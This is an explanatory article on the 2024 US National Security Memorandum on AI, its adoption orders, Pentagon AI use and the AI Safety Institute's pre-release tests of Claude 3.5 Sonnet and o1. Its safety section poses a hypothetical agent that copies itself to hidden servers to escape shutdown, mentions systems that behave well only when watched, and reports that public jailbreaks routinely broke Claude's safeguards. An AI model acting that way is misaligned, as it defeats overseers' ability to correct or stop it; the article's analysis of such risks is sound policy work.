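# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI: its safety provisions and what became of them

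## What the memorandum was and how it came about

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) is an order on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden gave to US defense, intelligence and other federal agencies on 24 October 2024. It was the first national security memorandum on AI. Biden told the agencies to adopt the most capable AI systems quickly, put a new Commerce Department office in charge of testing models with the companies that build them, and called for limits on the agencies' own use of AI. President Donald Trump, who took office three months later, replaced the memorandum with his own in June 2026.

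### An order to agencies

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its force comes from the president's authority over its recipients. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a list of 26 officials, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. These officials had to carry it out as far as existing law and congressional funding allowed.

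No company is on the list. The drafters described what they wanted from AI developers as "voluntary", and they made the order to test at least two new models before release "subject to private sector cooperation". On the eve of publication, a reporter asked whether the administration would turn the companies' safety promises into binding rules. An unnamed senior official replied, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), that the emphasis was on "making commitments ourselves as a government".

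A president can impose requirements on companies when Congress has given him the power to do so. Biden used such a power a year before the memorandum, in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying the national defense, to make developers of very large models report their training plans and safety test results. The initial threshold for most models was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The public text of the memorandum contains no comparable requirement.

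Section 8(c) also rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so someone harmed by an agency's AI would have needed to sue under another law. The heads of seven departments and other bodies had to report to the president within 270 days, then annually for at least five years. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser to the National Security Council, pointed out in the online journal Just Security that the memorandum required no reports to Congress. The officials best placed to object if an agency missed a deadline all worked for the president.

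A president can cancel a predecessor's national security memorandum. Trump did so in a single sentence, section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This risk was obvious from the start, since Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed NSM-25. Only two of the dated tasks in the public text came due in that time: setting up a working group on buying AI and a coordination group of the agencies' chief AI officers. McKenzie (2024) noted in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, the day after the memorandum was published, that most of the deadlines would fall to the next administration.

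### From Executive Order 14110 to the signing

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, called for the memorandum. The order was his main one on AI and covered subjects from hiring to housing, but it left decisions about military and intelligence uses for later. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run a process among the agencies and send the president a draft memorandum. The draft had to guide the agencies in adopting AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and to direct action against adversaries' use of AI.

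The National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, drafted the memorandum. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) credits the council as a whole, and only Biden signed the document. As national security adviser, Jake Sullivan was one of the two officials responsible for the process. His senior staff members Maher Bitar, who coordinated intelligence and defense policy, and Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology, discussed the draft in public in June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say* (2024). Chhabra has since become head of national security policy at the AI developer Anthropic, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI and a former NSC director, also spoke for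 the memorandum. When an interviewer suggested that it read like the work of a different administration from the 2023 order, he answered that "the same people" had written Biden's AI policies, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Bitar called the job "a complex task" and expected to finish on time. The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024. Biden signed the memorandum 90 days later, 12 days before the presidential election. The deadline applied to the draft, not to the signature, so the drafters may have met it. Buchanan later said that the White House had met every deadline in the executive order.

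The finished memorandum covered more than had been commissioned. Section 4.8 concerned AI in military and intelligence work, and what adversaries might do with AI. The final text also deals with visas for engineers, electricity for data centers, the supply of chips, and the testing of commercial models before their release. Buchanan's account helps explain the wider scope. He said the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, space flight and radar, so the government understood those technologies and could shape them. Private companies were paying for frontier AI, and "we have very little control over what companies put out". A memorandum limited to the government's own systems would have left out most of what mattered.

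CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reports that, according to officials, early Cold War strategy papers inspired the memorandum's drafters. One was NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a huge American arms buildup in answer to the Soviet nuclear program. CSIS finds the comparison imperfect because the memorandum proposes no such buildup. It seems at least as important a difference that in 1950 the government owned the weapons it was writing about.

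### The memorandum, the Framework and the annex

Biden set three objectives:

- The United States must lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
- The government must put powerful AI to work for national security, "with appropriate safeguards".
- It must keep building an international framework for governing AI.

Each objective has its own section. Section 3, on American leadership, covers talent, computing power, protection against foreign spies and, at some length, safety testing. Section 4 combines the orders to adopt AI and to manage its risks, and section 5 covers diplomacy. The remaining sections cover coordination, definitions and legal boilerplate. Safety is in the document's long title but has no section of its own. The drafters put the testing of companies' models under leadership because they reasoned that a country that could test AI reliably would also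 stay ahead in it. They focused mainly on frontier AI models, which they defined as general-purpose systems near the best performance at the time.

The detailed rules for agencies are in a companion document published the same day, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security" (the Framework). It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others, and unlike the memorandum it applies to all AI, old or new. The rules were deliberately kept separate from the memorandum, and a committee of deputies at the NSC could revise them without going back to the president. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, praised this arrangement in Just Security as a way to let the rules keep up with the technology. It did not protect them from a president who wanted to scrap them entirely.

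The memorandum also has a classified annex, and the public knows only its general subject. The memorandum describes it as covering "sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and an official on the White House press call said that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". Aram Gavoor, a law professor who attended the launch, understood it to concern export controls, but said in *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024) that he had not seen it. The public text required agencies to report on their "taskings" under the annex as well, so the annex contains orders, but nobody outside the government can check whether the agencies carried them out.

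### National security systems

The memorandum's rules on agencies' own use of AI apply to "covered agencies": the intelligence agencies, and any other agency when it uses AI as part of a national security system. Under federal law, as the law firm Covington summarizes it, that is roughly a government computer system for intelligence, code-breaking, military command, weapons or other military and intelligence missions, or one that the government keeps classified. The drafters exempted the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff.

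Until October 2024, the government's AI rules did not cover national security systems. In March of that year, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-24-10, which set safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety but did not apply to national security systems. Biden's 2023 order had also excluded AI in those systems from its guidelines on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, recalled that it too had made an exception for national security, which he called a "tricky 'out' for AI policy".

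Part of the reason is that national security systems have their own line of supervision. A special committee sets policy for their cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, acts as their "National Manager". Biden kept the same division for AI. Instead of extending the civilian rules to intelligence agencies and the military, he had the Framework written as a national security counterpart to M-24-10, following it as closely as was feasible. Trump kept the separate supervision of national security systems in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

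This filled the gap on paper, but outsiders can't easily tell which set of rules applies to a system, because a single agency can run systems under both. Immigration and domestic law enforcement are especially unclear. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, welcomed the new rules in Just Security but complained that outsiders could not tell which programs would come under them and which under OMB's. Some of the experts who reviewed the text for DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objected that the term is so broad that agencies might apply it inconsistently.

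### Safety provisions and the harms they address

The safety provisions cover companies' AI models and the government's own use of AI. Under section 3.3, government experts test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, leads this work, and companies can decline to take part. Under section 4.2 and the Framework, officials must observe limits when their own agencies use AI, although the Framework lets an agency's chief AI officer waive many of the safeguards.

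Under section 3.3(d), the agency that wants to use an AI system, not the institute, judges whether it is fit for the government's own national security use. Even after the institute had tested a model for what a terrorist might do with it, the Pentagon would still have to find out for itself whether the model was reliable enough for a command post.

It also matters what sort of harm a provision is meant to prevent.

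Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, for example when a terrorist gets a chatbot to correct the mistakes in his recipe for nerve gas.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a system failing or by people trusting it too much. For example, image-recognition software trained on desert footage might label a school bus in a snowy town as a missile launcher, and an analyst might believe it.

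Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, if an AI agent that maintains a network found that the administrators planned to shut the agent down, it might copy itself to servers they didn't know about and keep operating.

Nobody intends an accident or a loss of control, but after an accident people can still shut the system down. The analyst's software stops when someone turns it off, whereas the agent's off switch has failed. The two problems also need different remedies. Screening users helps against the terrorist but not the agent, and an accuracy test might catch the mislabeled bus but would miss a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

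Section 3.3 opens by mentioning risks from "deliberate misuse and accidents". The memorandum's definition of AI safety also covers "unintended behavior of AI models". Biden's 2023 order had been more explicit. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The main dates are these:

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which calls for the memorandum.
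- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs the memorandum, and the White House publishes it with the Framework.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*; the memorandum, a separate directive, remains.
- **31 January 2025:** The Federal Register (2025) prints Trump's order for a review of all actions taken under the revoked order.
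- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, the date given in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and so rescinds and replaces the memorandum.

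## The order to adopt frontier AI faster

Biden's officials worried that American companies would build the best AI models but American agencies would be slow to use them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024 that the country could have the best team and still lose because "we didn't put it on the field". *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) is the fullest public defense of the memorandum's adoption orders, which are in sections 3.1, 3.2 and 4.1.

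### What agencies had to do

Most of the adoption orders were for studies and recommendations. The White House text did not tell any agency to buy a particular system.

Frontier models need large clusters of specialized chips, so the memorandum required the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated a computing center. The office of the White House chief of staff was to "coordinate" faster permits for data centers and power lines. CSIS read "coordinate" as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority. Sullivan spoke of adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years, to a national generating capacity that CSIS put at 1,250 gigawatts.

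The departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security had to use all their legal powers to bring vetted foreign AI experts into the country. Agencies also had to revise their hiring policies and speed up security clearances where appropriate.

The procurement order was the most concrete. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and the group had 210 days to recommend changes to the government's purchasing rules. The aims were quicker purchases, simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams, and objective measures of a system's safety. The recommendations would go to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which only had to "consider" proposing amendments, so the order didn't guarantee a new rule even if every deadline was met.

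Officials must approve an AI system before it can run on a classified network. Section 4.1(g) directed agencies to take all appropriate steps to "accelerate responsible approval". It set no deadline or target, so it would be hard to show that an agency had disobeyed.

The drafters also wanted agencies to share models. The same general-purpose model can summarize intelligence reports and plan fuel deliveries, so agencies have less reason to commission separate tools. Sullivan added that these models cost much more to train and run than older, narrower ones. But a fault in a shared model affects every agency that uses it. Section 4.1(k) partly addressed this by calling for procedures for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to warn each other when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks.

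Section 3.2 concerned theft, mainly of what it called critical technical artifacts. The most important of these were model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to develop it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Intelligence officials had to review their priorities in light of this threat and list the weak points in the AI supply chain. The committee that vets foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose such secrets. The public text set no security standard for the companies that held the weights, but Sullivan promised them timely warnings about spies and hackers.

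Counted from the signing, the main deadlines fell as follows:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | Set up the working group on buying AI | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence |
| 22 January 2025 | Convene agencies on faster visas for people in sensitive technologies | National security adviser |
| 22 January 2025 | Review intelligence priorities to cover threats to US AI companies | NSC staff, Director of National Intelligence |
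| 22 April 2025 | List the ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain | Director of National Intelligence |
| 22 May 2025 | Recommend changes to purchasing rules | The working group |
| 24 October 2025 | Report on combining agencies' AI efforts | Chief AI officers' coordination group |

CSIS credited the White House with picking the right problems but pointed out that agencies had known about these problems for years and had struggled to reform. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) asked why, if agencies could fix hiring and purchasing for AI, they had not done so for cybersecurity or cloud computing.

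### The argument that limits bring speed

Sullivan answered partly that agencies had lacked clear rules. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, and safety standards would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down".

He was talking about two uncertainties. An analyst may not know whether she is allowed to use a chatbot to summarize intercepted messages, or whether the summary is accurate. A rule about permitted uses settles the first question, but the second requires testing.

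On the White House press call the evening before the speech, a senior official said that agencies experimented and adopted less where policy and law were unclear, so a list of prohibitions would speed them up. CSIS added a motive that Sullivan had left out, which is that staff in a huge bureaucracy fear for their careers if they break a regulation they have never heard of. A published list of banned uses, with a procedure for the risky ones, removes some of that fear. CSIS's version of the argument seems to me the most believable.

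Still, neither the official on the call nor Sullivan in his speech named an agency that had held back because it lacked rules. Sullivan cited the precedent of early railroads, which he said ran faster once they had safety standards. The comparison fits testing better than prohibitions, because better brakes make a fast train safer, while a rule about who must approve a use doesn't change the model.

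In Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon*, Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had recently left a senior Pentagon post working on AI, also praised the memorandum's balance. But he favored rapid adoption on the condition that the technology and the testing environment let an agency "validate the ability to do it safely". He also said that the Pentagon and other agencies had decades of experience writing policies for safe AI, which, if true, would make the Pentagon the department least likely to have been waiting for guidance.

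### Objections

Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024) called the White House's position "a big bet". One reason to doubt it is that even clear rules take time and work to follow. Under the Framework, an agency had to assess a high-impact system's risks and benefits, check its data, test it in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Just Security that China would not respect American limits, and wanted officials to keep checking that the Framework's categories did not rule out useful work.

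Defenders could reply that the limits were light. The Framework contained few outright bans, and officials could waive or revise much of the rest. That is a fair answer to Pugh, but it weakens Sullivan's argument that certainty would speed adoption, because rules that officials can waive or rewrite at short notice provide less certainty. The net effect would depend on how many officials had been waiting for permission and how many would have gone ahead without it, since the Framework would speed up the first group and slow down the second. The White House gave no estimate of either number.

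In Military Times' *US needs more AI investment, not just guardrails, defense experts say* (2024), Alex Miller, the chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, instead blamed slow adoption on a lack of cloud storage, computing power and money, which clear rules would have done little to fix. Sullivan conceded that there could be critical gaps in research funding and said the White House would raise them with Congress. Axios' *Winning the AI race* (2024) found defense contractors generally pleased to know what was "fair game", though they also stood to sell more.

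But a race could also weaken caution. US and Chinese officials each have a reason to cut a test short if they think the other country is about to deploy a system. Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official, objected in Just Security that Sullivan's closing line about winning "the competition for the 21st century" left little room for humility and would not help build bridges to China. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security doubted that frontier models deserved so much of the effort, since many of the most useful military applications of AI to date had little to do with them.

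Sullivan replied that falling behind is dangerous too, and that competing with China did not rule out talking to it. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks. Biden seems to have seen the difficulty. According to Sullivan, during two or three months of discussion the president asked how anyone could be confident that the standards would be enforced "through crisis and contingency".

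Two items from September 2026 suggest that the pressure was real. The Pentagon's chief AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Records that the Intercept obtained through a lawsuit also show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). This request could have an innocent reason, since a chatbot that won't discuss explosives is no use to a bomb-disposal team. But refusals are also one of a developer's safeguards, and reducing them makes safety depend more on the user's caution.

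### Pentagon adoption in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon was already exploring generative AI before the memorandum. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a Pentagon group called Task Force Lima studied the technology for almost 18 months and then endorsed further investment.

The large contracts came under Trump. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI one each with the same ceiling, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The contracts were for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The total would reach $800 million only if the office used every option, and that would be less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's annual budget of roughly a trillion dollars.

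In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for office work and other tasks. Google's Gemini was available first. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

Use grew very quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when Trump's second term began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, and about half a million used such tools nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Graham's report, published within a day or so of Harper's, gives a figure of more than 2 million users in a single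 week. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the officials were counting differently. The half million regular users are a better measure of adoption, because the larger totals can include people who logged in only once.

Progress on classified networks is harder to measure. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcements gave no sums or starting dates, and that some of the companies were still finalizing contracts. The list did not include Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, but its model Claude was already running on classified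 networks inside Maven, a military software system from Palantir. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Two years earlier, the memorandum had called for the procurement group to secure "access to a wide range of AI systems" for the government.

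### How much the memorandum contributed

The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, so all the contracts and agreements up to then were formally consistent with a standing order to adopt frontier AI. Showing that the order caused them is much harder. The procurement group's recommendations were due on 22 May 2025 and OpenAI got its contract the following month, so the council could hardly have rewritten the purchasing rules in between.

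The War Department's release on the May 2026 agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, credited the department's own AI Acceleration Strategy and the orders of Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, rather than the memorandum. That proves little, because an administration is unlikely to credit its predecessor. Hegseth's letter introducing GenAI.mil is better evidence that adoption had other causes. "I expect every member of the department to log in," he wrote, as quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Staff also had a much better tool. Mazol described what they had used before as "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere.

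The growth of GenAI.mil does little to confirm Sullivan's theory either. The platform began with unclassified work such as planning and administration, much of which probably fell outside the Framework, which was written for national security systems. Using Gemini to draft a travel policy, for example, did not require a ruling on high-impact uses. Classified work would be a fairer test, but the Pentagon has published no comparable figures for it.

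Miller's complaint about computing power has proved more accurate, although use grew about twentyfold despite the shortage. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said, "We don't have the capacity." He wanted the department to choose models no larger than each job required.

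## Testing of frontier models by the AI Safety Institute

The companies that supply the Pentagon's chatbots sell much the same models to other customers. Section 3.3 of the memorandum dealt with what those other users might do with them. It assigned most of the work of assessing this to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

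### The institute's tasks

Subsection 3.3(c) of the memorandum made AISI the government's main contact for companies willing to submit a model for testing, before or after its release. It also required AISI to build a lasting ability to lead unclassified pre-release tests covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Where appropriate, AISI also had to look at privacy, discrimination and free expression. The Energy Department remained responsible for testing for nuclear risks, and other agencies were to run the classified tests.

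Subsection 3.3(e) required AISI, by 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two unreleased frontier models, issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. AISI also had to send the president a report by 21 July 2025 and at least one a year after that.

The tests of unreleased models had to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
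- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

AISI could add further risks to the list. The order required AISI only to "pursue" testing, and companies were free to refuse, so AISI would arguably have complied by asking, even if every company had declined.

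### After a worrying result

If AISI's testers had found that an unreleased model could guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus, they would have had to tell the developer, the national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies before the release. They would also have had to share any suitable remedies, such as training the model to refuse such questions or putting a filter between the model and its users. If another agency had made the discovery, under section 3.3(e)(iv) AISI would still have been responsible for telling the developer.

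The developer then decided whether to fix the model, postpone it or release it on schedule. Section 3.3 gave AISI no power to block or delay a release and did not require it to warn the public. A president could have looked for authority to intervene in other laws, and the national security adviser could have influenced a developer informally. But AISI itself could only inform and persuade, and a developer annoyed by its advice could decline to share its next model.

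The arrangement let AISI start work without waiting for an act of Congress, and companies had less reason to hide things from testers who couldn't punish them. But it works worst with the companies that most need testing, those that are both careless and in a hurry.

### Models for the government's own use

Subsection 3.3(d) made a national security agency acquiring a model, rather than AISI, responsible for evaluating it. Agencies could also run their own tests on a model before its public release to decide whether to buy it.

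This split has a practical reason. AISI wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An intelligence agency that wants to translate intercepted calls needs to know how often the model misunderstands a dialect. AISI's unclassified tests could not have measured that, and the agency may have to use secret recordings to find out.

But the split also let a company decline AISI's test and still sell the model to the Pentagon, because section 3.3 did not make the test a condition of sale. An agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, but AISI had to brief other agencies only "as appropriate". An agency under orders to adopt AI quickly would be judging its own purchases, with the Framework's rules as the main check, and might never see what AISI had found about the same model.

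### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI had started this work before the memorandum required it. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

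The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic already had the institutes' findings when it released its model on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Read strictly, only the o1 test counts toward the two that the memorandum ordered, but if the earlier Sonnet test also counts, AISI reached the target more than four months early. The testing program already existed when the memorandum made it a presidential order.

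US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a four-step procedure in their technical report on the Claude test. Staff first ran a trial version on a small set of tasks and looked for problems that might hide what the model could do, such as confusing instructions. They then fixed the problems, ran the full tests, and reviewed the results.

For many tasks, the testers set the model up as an agent. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action, such as a command to run. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of time. For hacking tasks, the tools included a program that turns compiled software back into readable code.

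The main scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared each new model with several that were already public.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best model compared with Claude | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, US (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
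| Hacking challenges, UK ("apprentice" level) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the American test on improving other AI models, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result. The other percentages are shares of tasks solved.

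Neither model was far ahead of those already on sale. The testers singled out only one new ability, in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved.

In biology, AISI tested Claude on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills such as reading tables and working with DNA sequences. The benchmark's makers had also tested human experts with doctorates on it. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than the experts in every category AISI tried except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Such tools also improved o1's results. The British institute withheld its own biology findings on both models.

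AISI also attacked Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute added its own attacks and also routinely got past the safeguards. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy found the biology and safeguard results alarming.

The safeguard result seems to me less alarming than it sounds, because other companies' models had the same weakness, so an attacker gained little from Claude's. NIST also noted that a developer can have defenses outside the model. The biology result deserves more attention because it shows that a model's score without tools can badly understate what a user could do with the model. However, answering a multiple-choice question about a DNA sequence is much easier than growing a pathogen.

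The institutes told Anthropic about the problems they had found in the Claude test, and Anthropic released the model. The company may have made changes first, or judged that its other defenses were good enough. The published findings don't show which, and neither the agreements nor the later memorandum required the company to explain.

### How much the scores prove

A score of around 40% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Claude's 32.5% and a rival's 35% differ by one challenge, which is too little to show that either model is better.

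The two tests also produced different scores for the same models. The o1 test compared o1 with the four models from the Claude test, which were OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and the old and new versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the British apprentice-level challenges, none of the four scored above 36% in the results published in November 2024, but the best scored 46% in December. On the American test of improving other AI models, the best score among the four fell from 57% to 49%. The testers may have changed the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts, or used a different version of a model. A 10-point difference between models may therefore reflect the test setup as much as the models.

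Most of the known errors would make the model seem less capable than it is. The testers had limited time and spent much less on each task than a person would be paid to do it. They expected ordinary users to discover better techniques and more thorough jailbreaks after the release. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and NIST warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one in a few weeks with an unfinished version doesn't show that the model lacks one.

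US AISI and UK AISI therefore warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The warning was honest, but it left the public's main question, whether a model was safe to release, unanswered. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentioned that the institutes had tested a version of o1 but omitted their results, which NIST published 13 days later.

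Neither test had a separate part on chemical weapons or autonomous malicious behavior, both of which were on the memorandum's list. The tests of software engineering and of improving other AI models come closest to the list's item on automating AI development, but they measured ordinary engineering, not the creation of dangerous models.

Specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped AISI test o1. NIST's account of the earlier Claude test mentions no such help. This change is consistent with the memorandum's instruction that AISI coordinate with other agencies, although they may have been planning to cooperate anyway.

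### Guidance for developers

AISI had also started on the guidance before the memorandum, publishing a first draft in July 2024. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It cites section 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum as one of its legal bases. The government defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

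The draft sets seven objectives for a developer. It should:

- identify how people might misuse the model;
- plan how to manage the risk;
- protect the model from unauthorized access;
- measure the risk;
- reduce it before release;
- watch for misuse afterward;
- disclose what it has done.

The measure used is "marginal" risk, meaning the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. A model adds little risk by reciting a procedure that is in every university library, but it may add much more by finding the error that has been ruining a would-be poisoner's experiments, even if it reveals no secret. This measure sensibly avoids blaming AI for harm that textbooks already make possible. But it requires estimating what a malicious person could have done alone, and according to the draft, testers have trouble simulating such people realistically.

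AISI received comments from more than 70 experts on the first version of its guidelines on misuse risk, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The updated version added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download.

The memorandum called for guidance on measuring weapons-related and cyber abilities, harassment and impersonation, preventing misuse, testing safeguards, and managing risk throughout a model's life. The draft addresses each of these topics, and its coverage includes sexual images of real people made without their consent.

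AISI's guidance does not cover accidents, an exclusion stated in a footnote. The memorandum had called for guidance on "safety, security, and trustworthiness", which is broader than misuse, but three of the five topics it listed named misuse or weapons. AISI could reasonably conclude that misuse was the priority. A developer worried about a model causing harm without a malicious user would have to consult NIST's more general publications.

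The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, which left AISI about five weeks to finalize the text before the deadline. The text would have been voluntary even once finalized.

### Benchmarks and the report to the president

Section 3.3(e)(iii) called for benchmarks of a model's general abilities in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. These abilities matter for security because a model that gets much better at chemistry will probably get better at dangerous chemistry too.

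In October and November 2024, AISI tried out joint testing with the British and Singaporean institutes to learn how institutes in different countries could run the same test. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already public, on three existing benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. The exercise produced no new benchmark, and NIST acknowledged that two of the three used were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

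In February 2025 the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, was published on 28 October 2026, 18 months after the memorandum's deadline and nearly five months after Trump rescinded it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best model answered about 67% correctly.

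The models' handling of potentially harmful questions was more worrying than their ability in chemistry. They often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, and how often they answered did not depend on whether the risk outweighed the benefit. This result is hard to interpret without seeing the questions, since a model that refused every question with a conceivable harmful use would be useless to a chemist. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

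DualChem addresses the chemical risks that the 2024 tests did not cover, but it is not the broad measure of science, mathematics and code that section 3.3(e)(iii) described.

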